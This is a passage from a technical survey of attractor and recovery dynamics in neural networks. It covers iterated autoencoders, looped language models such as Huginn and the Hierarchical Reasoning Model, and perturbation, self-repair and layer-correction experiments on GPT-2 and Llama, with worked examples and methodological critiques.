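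The metric compares states that different inputs produce. A disturbance added directly to the hidden state can push it off the surface these states form, in a direction that no input would move it. A network may therefore compress differences in an irrelevant input without recovering from a disturbance of the same size in another direction.

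## Attractors in autoencoders and looped models

An autoencoder's output has the same form as its input, so an experimenter can repeatedly feed the output back in. Looped models repeat a block of their own layers. Because of this repetition, both can have attractors in the full sense. In some autoencoders, the attractors are the training images. Most looped language models studied so far also settle into a state, but that state may give a wrong answer.

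### How a training example becomes an attractor

In an iterated autoencoder, the state is the image and each step is one pass through the network. If the network reproduces a training image exactly, that image is a fixed point. It is an attractor if every eigenvalue of the network's Jacobian at that image has magnitude less than 1.

Low training error does not guarantee this, since a network that copies every input unchanged has no error but never corrects a disturbance. For an example that has no error and does correct disturbances, suppose the inputs are single numbers and the training examples are 0 and 1. The function f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ reproduces both exactly and has slope zero at both. Applying it repeatedly, starting from 0.4, gives 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101 and 0.028, and the values continue toward 0. Starting values between 0.5 and 1 lead to 1. The point 0.5 is an unstable fixed point,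 although it is not a training example, because the curve has to cross the line y = x between two attractors.

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 500 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels until the error was at most 10⁻⁸. At all 500 images, every eigenvalue of the Jacobian had magnitude below 1, which is the condition for a fixed point to be an attractor. They estimate that a fixed point of an arbitrary map in d dimensions has roughly a 1 in 2ᵈ chance of being an attractor, and d is 12,288 for a colour image of this size. The training objective did not reward contraction, so something else about training must favour it.

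To test recovery, they covered parts of the training images with noise or coloured squares and iterated the network. An image counted as recovered if its error fell below 10⁻⁷. Even with half the image corrupted, the network recovered far more images than chance would explain. In two failures they show, the network ended at a different but similar training image, so the corruption had moved the state into another basin.

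They also looked for attractors that were not training images, since Hopfield's network often has such attractors. They started this network from 40,000 photographs outside the training set and 20,000 images of random noise, and every run ended at a training image. The search could still have missed an extra attractor with a very small basin, and some of their other networks did have extra attractors.

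A single pass through an autoencoder may not reveal its attractors. In a network trained on 2,000 handwritten digits, one pass could return a digit it had not been trained on almost unchanged, but repeated passes turned that digit into one of the training digits.

Training on a sequence can produce an attractor that is a cycle instead of a point. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to turn each of 389 frames of the film *Steamboat Willie* into the next, and the last into the first. When they applied the network repeatedly, starting from random noise, it went on to produce the film's frames in order.

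They found stored examples with every activation function and training method they tried, as long as the training error became small enough. But their proof covers only networks trained on a single example, so it does not explain how a network stores 500. In *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, Jiang and Pehlevan (2020) studied a simplified limit of such networks and found that with several examples, whether attractors form depends on the norm of the inputs.

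### A vector field in the latent space

Many autoencoders have an encoder E, which compresses the image x into a shorter latent vector z, and a decoder D, which turns z back into an image. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, iterate the latent vector instead of the image:

z(t+1) = E(D(z(t)))

The difference E(D(z)) − z defines a vector field on the latent space. It shows how far and in what direction one round of decoding and encoding moves each point z, and it is zero at fixed points. Iteration in image space and iteration in latent space have matching fixed points, because encoding an image that the autoencoder reproduces exactly gives a latent vector that decoding and re-encoding leave unchanged.

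Fumero and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes this map contract near the training data. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tends to shrink the Jacobian. Training with noisy or partly masked images teaches the network to send nearby inputs to the same output. In networks with several attractors, this contraction can only be local.

#### Memorisation

They trained 30 autoencoders on three sets of small images, with latent vectors of 2 to 512 numbers, and iterated each network from the training images until the states stopped changing. With 2 to 16 latent numbers, the decoded attractors closely resembled individual training images, and the networks performed poorly on new images. With more latent numbers, the resemblance weakened and performance on new images improved. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found memorisation in networks with far more capacity than their data needed,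 whereas here it came from latent vectors that were too small. The resemblance score was a cosine similarity, which can also be high for a blurred average of many images.

A similar change occurred during training. An autoencoder for handwritten digits with a 128-dimensional latent space began with a single attractor, which every starting point converged to. The number of distinct attractors then rose, and it levelled off at about the same time as the error on new images did. Attractors reached from random noise became steadily more like those reached from training images, but the paths from noise remained easy to tell apart from the paths from training images.

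#### Unfamiliar data

Because the paths differ, they can help detect unfamiliar images. Fumero and colleagues computed the attractors of 2,000 training images in a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet photographs. They followed each test image's path, averaged its distance from the nearest of these attractors, and treated a large average as a sign that the image was unfamiliar.

| Unfamiliar images from | AUROC, path score (%) | AUROC, nearest-neighbour baseline (%) |
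|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 91.2 | 42.6 |
| Places365 | 91.0 | 32.4 |
| Textures | 92.6 | 89.4 |
| iNaturalist | 91.3 | 68.6 |

AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The path score is useful on all four sets. The baseline does worse than guessing on two of them, so the size of the gap between the path score and the baseline is little evidence of how the method would compare with a good detector.

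Researchers can also use attractors to study a network without any data. Fumero and colleagues computed 4,096 attractors from random noise in the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then combined small subsets of them to reconstruct real images. On six datasets, these reconstructions had lower errors than those made from random perpendicular vectors. A comparison with vectors taken after a single round of decoding and encoding would have been more informative, because it would show whether reaching an attractor matters.

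### Models that iterate by design

#### Deep equilibrium models

In 2019, Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced deep equilibrium models, whose hidden state z is defined as a solution of z = F(z, x), where F is a block of layers and x is the input. A numerical solver starts from an uninformative state such as zero and searches for a z that makes the residual, F(z, x) − z, close to zero. A separate output layer turns z into a prediction. Training needs derivatives only at the solution, so its memory use does not grow with the number of solver steps.

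A solver can find a fixed point that isn't an attractor, as Sussillo and Barak's search in recurrent networks can. For example, the rule f(x) = 3 − 2x has a fixed point at 1 with slope −2. Iterating from 0 gives 3, −3, 9 and so on, moving further from 1 at each step. Anderson acceleration, a common solver, combines recent states so that their residuals cancel. From the first two states, 0 and 3, it goes straight to 1. To claim that the fixed point is an attractor, an experimenter would still have to compute the Jacobian there or iterate F without the solver.

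#### A recurrent-depth language model

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. Two layers turn the prompt into vectors e, a block R of four layers repeats, and two more layers produce the prediction:

s(0) = random noise, s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

The number of passes varied during training, averaging about 32, and the training objective did not require the state to settle. At inference, the model can stop when the KL divergence between the predictions of two successive passes falls below 0.0005. With this rule it scored 5.56 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, compared with 5.63 without it. It took on average 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. The rule tests whether the prediction has stopped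 changing, which can happen while the state is still changing.

Geiping and colleagues followed the state at individual tokens and saw three kinds of path. Many states converged to a point. Some orbited, such as the one at the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette. Others, which they call sliders, drifted in one direction. They measured convergence as the distance from the state after 128 passes, but this distance must fall to zero at pass 128 even for a slider. A better test is whether the step from one pass to the next keeps shrinking.

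*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as converged once its state changes by less than 2 per cent on every remaining pass. Tokens in the same text converged after different numbers of passes, and later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones.

Orbits and drifts appear to be rare. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that only 0.02 per cent of the tokens in a set of school mathematics questions did not reach a fixed point in Huginn. A long prompt describing the assistant's character raised this to 0.14 per cent. Their method counts an orbit as a fixed point if it stays within about 18 degrees of the final state, and they warn that the exact figures depend on such thresholds. According to *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), the orbits may take part in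 the computation or may be a slowly fading disturbance that only delays settling.

#### Why the loop needs the prompt on every pass

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models for 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae (770 million parameters) and a Llama model converted to a loop (1 billion parameters) settled quickly, while Ouro (1.4 billion parameters) kept drifting. In the three that settled, each layer in the looped block approached its own fixed point, so the state came to repeat the same sequence of values on every pass.

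Unlike the others, Ouro receives the prompt only at the start, which can limit how much the prompt affects the final state. For example, the rule s(i) = 0.5s(i−1) + e, which adds the prompt e at every step, settles at 2e from any starting state. Without e, it always settles at zero, so the prompt has no effect on the final state. More generally, *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that loops without the repeated prompt almost always have only isolated fixed points, and finitely many if the states are bounded. Such a loop cannot have a different resting state for each of an unlimited range of prompts.

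Repeating the prompt does not guarantee stability. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae with at most 16 passes, using a number, ρ, to set how much of the old state each pass carried over directly. With ρ = 0.25, predictions stayed equally good up to 128 passes, but with ρ = 1 they got worse beyond 16 passes.

#### Training a language model to output a fixed point

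Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, made the fixed point itself the output of a language model. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, first proposes an output vector y(0). A smaller network T then refines it:

y(t+1) = T(y(t), y(0))

An Anderson solver stops when the residual divided by the length of y falls below a chosen tolerance, or after a maximum number of steps. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), and CORE is an average score over benchmark tasks (higher is better).

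| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, validation text | Perplexity, Lambada | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 770 million | 13.08 | 22.37 | 22.4 |
| Parcae | 770 million | 12.49 | 19.71 | 25.1 |
| Attractor Model | 770 million | 12.09 | 15.21 | 26.8 |
| Transformer, twice the data | 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 17.26 | 25.5 |

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad say that their model outperforms the larger transformer, which is true on Lambada and CORE but not on the validation text. In a smaller comparison at 60 million parameters, their design averaged 8.4 solver steps and reached a perplexity of 34.1, while a deep equilibrium model averaged 14.6 steps and reached 42.2.

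After training, the backbone's first proposal was so close to the fixed point that decoding it without running the solver gave nearly the same quality. The fixed point therefore seems to matter mainly as a training target.

An Attractor Model's fixed point is not guaranteed to be an attractor, since an Anderson solver can also find unstable fixed points. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that training discourages these because the exact gradient contains the factor (I − J)⁻¹, where J is the Jacobian and I is the identity matrix, and this factor becomes badly behaved as the loop stops contracting. But to save computation, they trained their language models with an approximate gradient that omits this factor.

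### Do different starting states reach the same end?

The most direct test of a basin is to hold the prompt fixed, start the loop from many different states, and compare where they end. Huginn suits this test because it already starts from a random state. Geiping and colleagues plotted several starts for the same text and report that the paths were similar and showed the same kind of behavior each time, whether an orbit, a fixed point or a drift. They show this in a figure but don't report how often different starts agree across many prompts.

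*Solve the Loop* also compares starting states, but uses a separately trained model for each. Within the step limit, 71.3 per cent of tokens converged when the solver started from zero, 78.9 per cent when it started from random noise, and 99.7 per cent when it started from the backbone's proposal. These figures show which start is easiest to train with, but not whether a single model reaches the same end state from all three.

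*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) comes closer, with a puzzle-solving model that keeps its state on a sphere. The test runs the loop from eight starting states per puzzle and measures the largest angle between the eight end states. The result depends on a number λ, which sets how strongly each pass mixes in the puzzle:

- At λ = 0.1, the plain loop did not converge.
- At the trained value of 0.47, it reached an attracting fixed point on 91 per cent of puzzles. For one puzzle shown in detail, all eight runs ended at states that gave the correct solution.
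- Above 0.7, it converged within a few passes to a single fixed point, which no longer solved the puzzle.

Runs from different starting states can therefore all converge to the same wrong answer. Strong enough mixing provably gives a single fixed point, but no theorem guarantees that this point is the solution.

In other models, the starting state determines the answer. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small looped network that solves difficult Sudoku puzzles. For one puzzle, they started the loop from points across a two-dimensional slice of its state space and found two attractors. The loop reached the solution in one or two passes when it started closer to the correct attractor, but when it started closer to the other, it stayed near a wrong grid for many passes, sometimes permanently.

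By the strict definition, a state that eventually leaves the wrong grid without being disturbed was passing through a slow region, like the ghosts in recurrent networks, and was never in that grid's basin. In Ren and Liu's model, some states leave this way and others stay at the wrong grid.

### Settled but wrong

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model solves 55 per cent of the very hard puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. In some of its failures the state wanders or oscillates, and in others it converges to a wrong grid. In Ren and Liu's example, the wrong grid broke few Sudoku rules, and moving from its state toward the correct one slightly increased the number of broken rules before reducing it to zero. Ren and Liu suggest that the loop behaves as if it were reducing the number of broken rules and got stuck in a local minimum, but they think it is too early to say that the model really does this.

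Adding noise to the latent state usually made the model unstable instead of freeing a stuck run. Changing the puzzle's form worked better, since the model often didn't get stuck on another form of the same puzzle. Ren and Liu swapped the digits around to make nine equivalent puzzles, ran the model on each, and took a majority vote among the runs that halted. Accuracy rose to 73.2 per cent. Adding votes from ten saved versions of the model and changing the training data raised it to 96.9 per cent.

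The model can also move away from a correct answer. On puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it often found the solution and then spoiled it on later passes, and it stayed stable only about 75 per cent of the time. It had been trained only on very hard puzzles, so it had little training in keeping a nearly complete grid unchanged. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed the problem.

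Some designs guarantee a fixed point. In *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026), the state is a set of probabilities for each puzzle cell, and every update keeps it within a bounded convex set, so a fixed point must exist whatever the weights are. However, a fixed point doesn't necessarily attract other states. For example, the rule 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1 has a fixed point at 0.5, but starting from 0.2, it alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. A fixed point can also be a wrong answer, as when a few of the paper's Sudoku puzzles settled at a stable but incorrect grid.

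Damping, which moves the state only a fraction η of the distance to the block's output on each pass, can stop such alternation. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi et al., 2026) proves that a small enough η makes a fixed point attract if the real part of every eigenvalue is below 1. For example, an eigenvalue of −1.5 makes a disturbance grow and change sign on each pass, but with η = 0.5 the factor becomes −0.25 and the disturbance fades. Damping doesn't move the fixed points, so it can turn an unstable one into an attractor, whether its answer is right or wrong. A study should therefore state whether it tested the damped or the original loop.

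Looped language models can also contract while giving bad answers. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) injects noise of increasing strength into several such models. In one, LoopUS, the loop still contracted at noise levels that ruined 71 to 89 per cent of the generated answers.

Measurements taken after a model has settled also give little information about how it got there. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) trained 64 looped transformers to perfect accuracy on inputs of the lengths seen in training. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Skipping a pass near the end, comparing Jacobians between passes and comparing states did not distinguish the models that did well on longer inputs from those that did badly. At a fixed point, another pass changes nothing, whether the earlier passes carried out a general method or a shortcut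 that works only for short inputs.

A state can thus settle without being correct, and for Sudoku a program can check for both. It can test a settled grid against the rules without knowing the solution and restart the loop from another state if the grid breaks a rule, as *Reasoning on the Simplex* proposes. Most questions people ask a language model can't be checked this way.

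## Recovery across the layers of a transformer

The layers of a standard transformer cannot have an attractor in the full sense, but researchers can disturb the residual stream at one layer and check whether the disturbance has shrunk by a later one. In GPT-2, the output barely changes unless the disturbance to an early layer is quite large. In Llama 3.1 8B, later layers reduce some disturbances along the direction in which the experimenter introduced them. Neither result shows that the whole state returns to its undisturbed trajectory.

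### Activation plateaus in GPT-2 small

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that represents each position as a vector of 768 numbers. They ran the model on 10-token excerpts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and changed the vector at the last position just after the first layer. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the change.

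In one version of the experiment, rotating the vector toward a random target at constant norm barely changed the divergence until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Rotating a vector of norm 100 by that angle moves it a distance of 68, so the plateau extends well beyond the tiny perturbations that a Jacobian describes.

A flat start is weak evidence of a plateau, because the KL divergence starts flat in any smooth model. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. Raising one token's score by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.001, and raising it by 1 gives 0.12, so a change ten times larger produces a divergence about a hundred times larger.

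Heimersheim and Mendel also drew random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and perturbed them in the same way. The KL divergence rose immediately, unlike with real activations. A cause that affects all vectors equally, such as the shape of the KL divergence near zero, cannot explain this difference.

Heimersheim cautions that the comparison may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on vectors unlike those it normally computes. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial vectors that resemble real activations more closely, using the directions that sparse autoencoders find. These autoencoders are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, usually called features. The more realistic vectors still lacked the plateaus.

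The plateau is limited evidence of recovery for two reasons. First, the output can be stable even when the state is not, although Heimersheim and Mendel say that the difference between real and random starting points also appears in the distance between late-layer activations. Second, they perturbed only the last position, so attention could bring in information from the nine unperturbed positions.

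### A better baseline for directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that moving an activation toward another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it toward a random vector. They took this as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to the directions of its own features. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) later found a flaw in the comparison.

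Moving from x toward y means adding a multiple of y − x, which also subtracts part of x. If x is (10, 0, 0) and y is (0, 10, 0), a step of length 5 toward y gives (6.5, 3.5, 0), which reduces the original content by 35 per cent. Lee and Heimersheim avoided this by using the difference between two activations that were both unrelated to the input. With y and z = (0, 0, 10) as those two activations, a step of length 5 along y − z gives (10, 3.5, −3.5), which leaves the original content in place.

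They tested this by perturbing the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layer 6, on about two million tokens from OpenWebText. Perturbations in directions computed by subtracting the original activation changed the output more than those in directions computed without this subtraction. Without it, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between random vectors with matching mean and covariance. Both of the original directions included the subtraction, so it is not obvious why it would produce a gap between them. But Heimersheim wrote in a note added to the earlier post that this effect may explain most of the gap.

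The evidence for plateaus held up better. When Lee and Heimersheim perturbed activations in the direction of sparse autoencoders' errors, the divergence again stayed low at first and then rose fairly steadily. For autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output, it stayed low up to a perturbation length of about 50 and then rose steeply. The average distance between two real activations was 82. They perturbed every token position, so information from intact positions cannot explain the plateaus. However, they did not repeat the comparison with random starting points, and they averaged the divergence over all tokens, which can hide differences between individual curves.

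They also found that random disturbances changed the output less when their directions were drawn uniformly from the whole space than when they were drawn with the covariance of real activations. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and uniform sampling doesn't reflect this. An experiment that uses only uniform noise may therefore overestimate how well a model tolerates the changes that occur in practice.

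### How plateaus build up in GPT-2 Large

Experiments from 2025 on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, show where in the model the plateaus arise. For two texts that differed only in the last token, the experimenters recorded that token's activation early in the model. They mixed the two activations in varying proportions, put each mixture back into the model and ran the remaining layers. To keep the mixtures from becoming unusually short, they rotated from one activation's direction to the other's and changed the norm gradually.

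If A and B are the later activations (or outputs) of the two unmixed runs and x is that of a mixture, its relative distance is

d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

The value of d is 0 when x equals A and 1 when x equals B. If A is (0, 0), B is (10, 0) and x is (3, 0), then d is 3/(3 + 7) = 0.3. If the model responded evenly to the mixing proportion, d would rise in a nearly straight line. Plateaus appear as stretches where d stays close to 0 or 1, with a steep boundary between them.

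A one-number example shows how many small effects can add up to a sharp boundary. Suppose every layer applies the rule 3x² − 2x³ from the autoencoder example, with its two attractors as A = 0 and B = 1. The relative distance is then simply x:

| Initial mixture | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.005 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.389 | 0.263 |
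| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.611 | 0.737 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.880 | 0.995 |

The mixtures at 0.10 and 0.30 end up almost identical, while those at 0.45 and 0.55 move from 0.1 apart to nearly 0.5 apart.

GPT-2 Large showed the same gradual sharpening for some pairs of texts, but others gave an almost straight line. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary steeper. Mixing the activations at a later layer left fewer layers to do this, so the plateaus were less pronounced. Over the same number of layers, early layers sharpened the boundary somewhat more than late ones.

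#### Why the feed-forward blocks matter

To find out which part of a layer produces the plateaus, the experimenters froze either the attention blocks or the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) at every layer. They replaced each frozen block's output with its average over all the mixtures, so it could no longer vary with the mixing proportion. Freezing the MLPs eliminated the plateaus, while freezing attention changed the curves little.

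The freezing experiment shows that variation in attention was not needed for the plateaus in these examples. Attention could in principle have produced plateaus, because it uses the softmax function to turn scores into weights that add up to 1, and these weights level off when one score is far above the rest. With two positions, raising one score from 4 to 8 above the other increases its weight only from 0.982 to almost 1.

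The MLPs were also most sensitive at the boundary, where small changes in the mixture had the largest effect on later activations. The experimenters measured each MLP's overall sensitivity for every mixture as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of its Jacobian.

LayerNorm could also have caused the plateaus. The residual stream vector became shorter near the boundary, and a disturbance of fixed length turns a short vector further than a long one, so LayerNorm is more sensitive there. But the plateaus were almost unchanged in a version of GPT-2 Large that had LayerNorm replaced by a linear operation. That version was made by further training the original model, which may have preserved behavior learned with LayerNorm. So a model can have plateaus without LayerNorm, but one trained without it from the start might not develop them.

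#### What relative distance leaves out

This design rules out the possibility that the model recovers A by attending to earlier positions, which is hard to exclude elsewhere. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so activations at those positions are the same in both runs and carry no information about whether the original last token came from A or B. Any return toward A must therefore depend on what is left of A in the mixture.

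However, the relative distance can fall even when the disturbance grows. Suppose A and B are 10 apart at one layer and a mixture of them is 1 away from A, so the relative distance is 0.1. If A and B are 100 apart at a later layer and the mixture is 5 away from A, the relative distance has fallen to 0.05, but the disturbance has grown fivefold. The plateaus show that later layers sort mixtures into two groups, but showing that the disturbance also contracts would require reporting ‖x − A‖ at every layer.

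### Moving the state of Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts made much larger changes to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, which they call teleportation. They recorded activations at the last position at all 64 steps for 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to find a two-dimensional plane. They then laid a grid over this plane, typically 10 by 10 points, and replaced the model's activation with the vector corresponding to each point.

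The prompt was a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." They compared the resulting trajectories with the undisturbed one:

- **Layers 7, 15 and 23.** The trajectories recovered best, with less variation and a lower mean squared distance from the undisturbed trajectory.
- **Layer 0.** The trajectories varied widely and often ended far away.
- **Layer 31.** The effect was even more drastic. The layers are numbered from 0, so this is the last one and leaves almost no opportunity to recover.

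The paper's abstract places the "attractor-like" behavior in the lower layers, but in these results recovery is best in the lower-middle through upper-middle layers. The text does not report each distance before and after recovery.

Mean squared distance is an absolute measure, so growth of the residual stream cannot create a false return, as it can with cosine similarity. A more serious problem is that the replacement states differ in only two coordinates. A point in the plane specifies those two, and Fernando and Guitchounts set the other 4,094 to their averages over all passages and layers. This similarity may keep the trajectories close together even if the layers don't contract differences between ordinary states.

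The replacement also removes almost everything specific to the prompt from the vector. Different passages follow similar paths through this plane, so a trajectory can return to the usual path without regaining the prompt's content. Comparing the recovered state with states from other prompts and measuring the distance in all 4,096 dimensions would help show whether that content returned. If the replacement left earlier positions intact, attention could also have restored some of the missing information.

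Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that teleportation may not show how a model responds to subtler changes. They suggest adding noise or swapping activations between inputs. They mention similar preliminary results in Gemma 2 but do not show the data.

### An injected concept that fades

Hahami and colleagues created a smaller, more targeted disturbance by injecting concept vectors into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To make a vector for "Dust", for example, they subtracted the average activation for a set of unrelated words from the activation for "Dust". They scaled the result to length 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it at one layer. They report that the disturbance's projection on the injected direction decayed exponentially over later layers.

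Growth of the residual stream cannot explain this decay, because the projection is an absolute measure. But the disturbance may have shifted to another direction, and other results in the same study indicate that its effects persisted.

In these experiments, the model read five sentences, one of which received the injection at layer 2. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which attend to the text independently. Hahami and colleagues measured how the injection changed each head's attention from the final position. In layer 3, all 32 heads increased their attention most to the injected sentence. In layers 20 to 31, an average of 37 per cent of heads still did so, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

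The model's emerging answer also came to depend on the injection. Hahami and colleagues asked the model for the number of the sentence that contained the "injected thought". They then used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at intermediate layers directly into token scores. The highest-scoring answer was correct 28 per cent of the time at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20. The final position therefore gained information about the disturbance while the injected direction was fading, so the state as a whole had not returned to its undisturbed trajectory by layer 20.

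Recovery is also only one possible explanation for the weak effect of late injections. The model identified the right one of ten sentences up to 88 per cent of the time after an injection at layer 2, but did no better than chance after injections at layer 11 or later. Hahami and colleagues attribute this partly to the model weakening the disturbance and partly to fewer layers remaining to use it. But they injected vectors with the same norms at every layer, and the state's norm grows with depth, so late injections were probably smaller relative to the state. Scaling each injection to a fixed fraction of the state's norm would remove this difference.

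### Self-repair after a component is removed

Researchers also disturb a model by removing, or ablating, one of its components. The model's output then often changes by less than the component's own contribution, because later components behave differently. This is called self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed individual attention layers while a model completed factual statements, and measured the effect on the score of the model's most likely next token. Another layer compensated for the loss. Removing a layer usually affected only a few later ones. This compensation occurred even though the model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

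Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair extended beyond factual statements. They removed single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution. Self-repair still occurred, but it did not fully restore the head's direct effect, and its strength was inconsistent.

A component's direct effect is the part of a token's final score that comes from the component's output without passing through later layers. If a head directly adds 3 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 1, later components have made up for the other 2.

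#### Compensating without restoring

Self-repair can bring the output back toward normal while the state moves further away. Suppose the residual stream has two entries and a token's score is their sum:

| | Intact run | Earlier component removed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier component writes | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Later component writes | (0, 2) | (0, 4) |
| Final state | (3, 2) | (0, 4) |
| Token's score | 5 | 4 |

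Without compensation, the score would have fallen to 2. The later component made up two-thirds of the loss, but the distance between the two states grew from 3 to about 3.6. To restore the state, the component would have had to write (3, 2).

Self-repair, which researchers usually measure by a token's score, is therefore not in itself evidence of an attractor or of contraction. A study of recovery could use the same ablations, but it would need to track the distance between the full residual streams in the runs with and without the ablation.

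Some compensation may not be a response to damage. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. If they lower it less when the token's lead is smaller, an ablation that reduces the lead will also weaken this effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* notes that researchers first came across self-repair partly as a by-product of copy suppression, in which some attention heads lower the score of a token that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared in the text. An ablation that makes the earlier layers predict the token less strongly also reduces the suppression.

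The final normalisation layer can have a similar effect. Suppose the token's unnormalised score is 30 and the divisor is 10, which gives a final score of 3. Removing a component that contributes 10 would reduce this to 2 if the divisor stayed the same. But if the removal also shortens the state so that the divisor falls to 8, the final score is 20/8 = 2.5. The score then falls by only half as much as expected, even though no later component has changed its output.

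A more general explanation is that each layer makes a small improvement to the current prediction. If one improvement is missing, later layers have more left to improve. Self-repair would then result from the model's normal computation and would not require dedicated backup components.

### Corrections from one layer to the next

Later layers also counteract earlier ones when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream, each the sum of a layer's attention and MLP outputs. They counted a correction whenever the cosine similarity between one layer's vector and the next layer's was −0.1 or lower.

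They chose this threshold because the similarities in Llama 3.1 8B formed two groups, a large one around −0.2 and a smaller one around +0.1, with a gap near −0.1. If two contributions have equal length and a similarity of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first and puts nearly all of its length into other directions. This similarity is still far from what chance would produce, since the similarity of two independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of only about 0.016. For real contributions from different tokens, the standard deviation is 0.033, which puts the threshold about three standard deviations below the mean.

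#### How often corrections occur

Patrawala and colleagues examined seven families of open models on about 100,000 tokens of text. Corrections were common in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, especially in the first two-thirds of the layers, but absent in GPT-2 and Phi. The effect was largely confined to neighbouring layers, since contributions from non-adjacent layers were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions.

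In 79,000 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B's own responses, the number of corrections varied by token. Across the model's 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, "sustainability" averaged 7.6 corrections, a line break averaged 12.4, and the number fragment "202" averaged 16.7. The marker that opens a text had none. In long documents, the number of corrections per token rose by about one for each additional 1,000 tokens of context. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that corrections help with tokens whose meaning depends on context, such as digits and punctuation.

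#### Testing for a response

A negative similarity could arise even if a layer did not respond to the one before it, for example if it always wrote a fixed vector that happened to oppose the previous layer's contribution. Patrawala and colleagues tested this by scaling a layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2 before the next layer received it. The next layer opposed larger contributions more strongly, and the relationship was close to linear. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, especially early in the model.

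This experiment disturbs the state, so its result is direct evidence about recovery. Suppose a layer normally contributes 1 unit in some direction and the next layer writes −0.2 in that direction, leaving 0.8. If the first contribution is removed, the next layer writes +0.3 instead, which halves the gap between the two runs from 1 to 0.5. If the next layer had written −0.2 in both runs, the gap would have stayed at 1 despite the negative similarity.

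The response began to weaken when Patrawala and colleagues increased the contribution to more than about three times its normal size. They suggest that steering vectors may need to be large to overcome this opposition.

#### Which directions the next layer opposes

The size of a layer's response to a disturbance depends on the disturbance's direction. Patrawala and colleagues measured this by computing the Jacobian J of the next layer's contribution. A small disturbance v becomes v + Jv after that layer, because the residual stream carries v forward and the layer adds Jv. The disturbance disappears if Jv = −v and grows by half if Jv = 0.5v.

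They averaged J with its transpose, which gives a matrix with perpendicular eigenvectors, and examined the 50 eigenvectors that made up the largest parts of the preceding contribution. Their eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5 in 50 cases with a correction, and around 0 in 50 cases without one. The next layer therefore seems to oppose some parts of the contribution and reinforce others, although these 50 eigenvectors accounted for only just over 15 per cent of the contribution's variance.

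About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, but this does not establish that the layer shrinks most disturbances, because averaging the Jacobian with its transpose removes any rotation. For example, let J have the rows (−1, −3) and (3, −1). The averaged matrix has two eigenvalues of −1, so using it in place of J would reduce every disturbance to zero. With J itself, v + Jv turns (1, 0) into (0, 3), which has no component in the original direction but is three times as long. The singular values of the full map from v to v + Jv would show whether disturbances shrink overall.

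#### What causes the corrections

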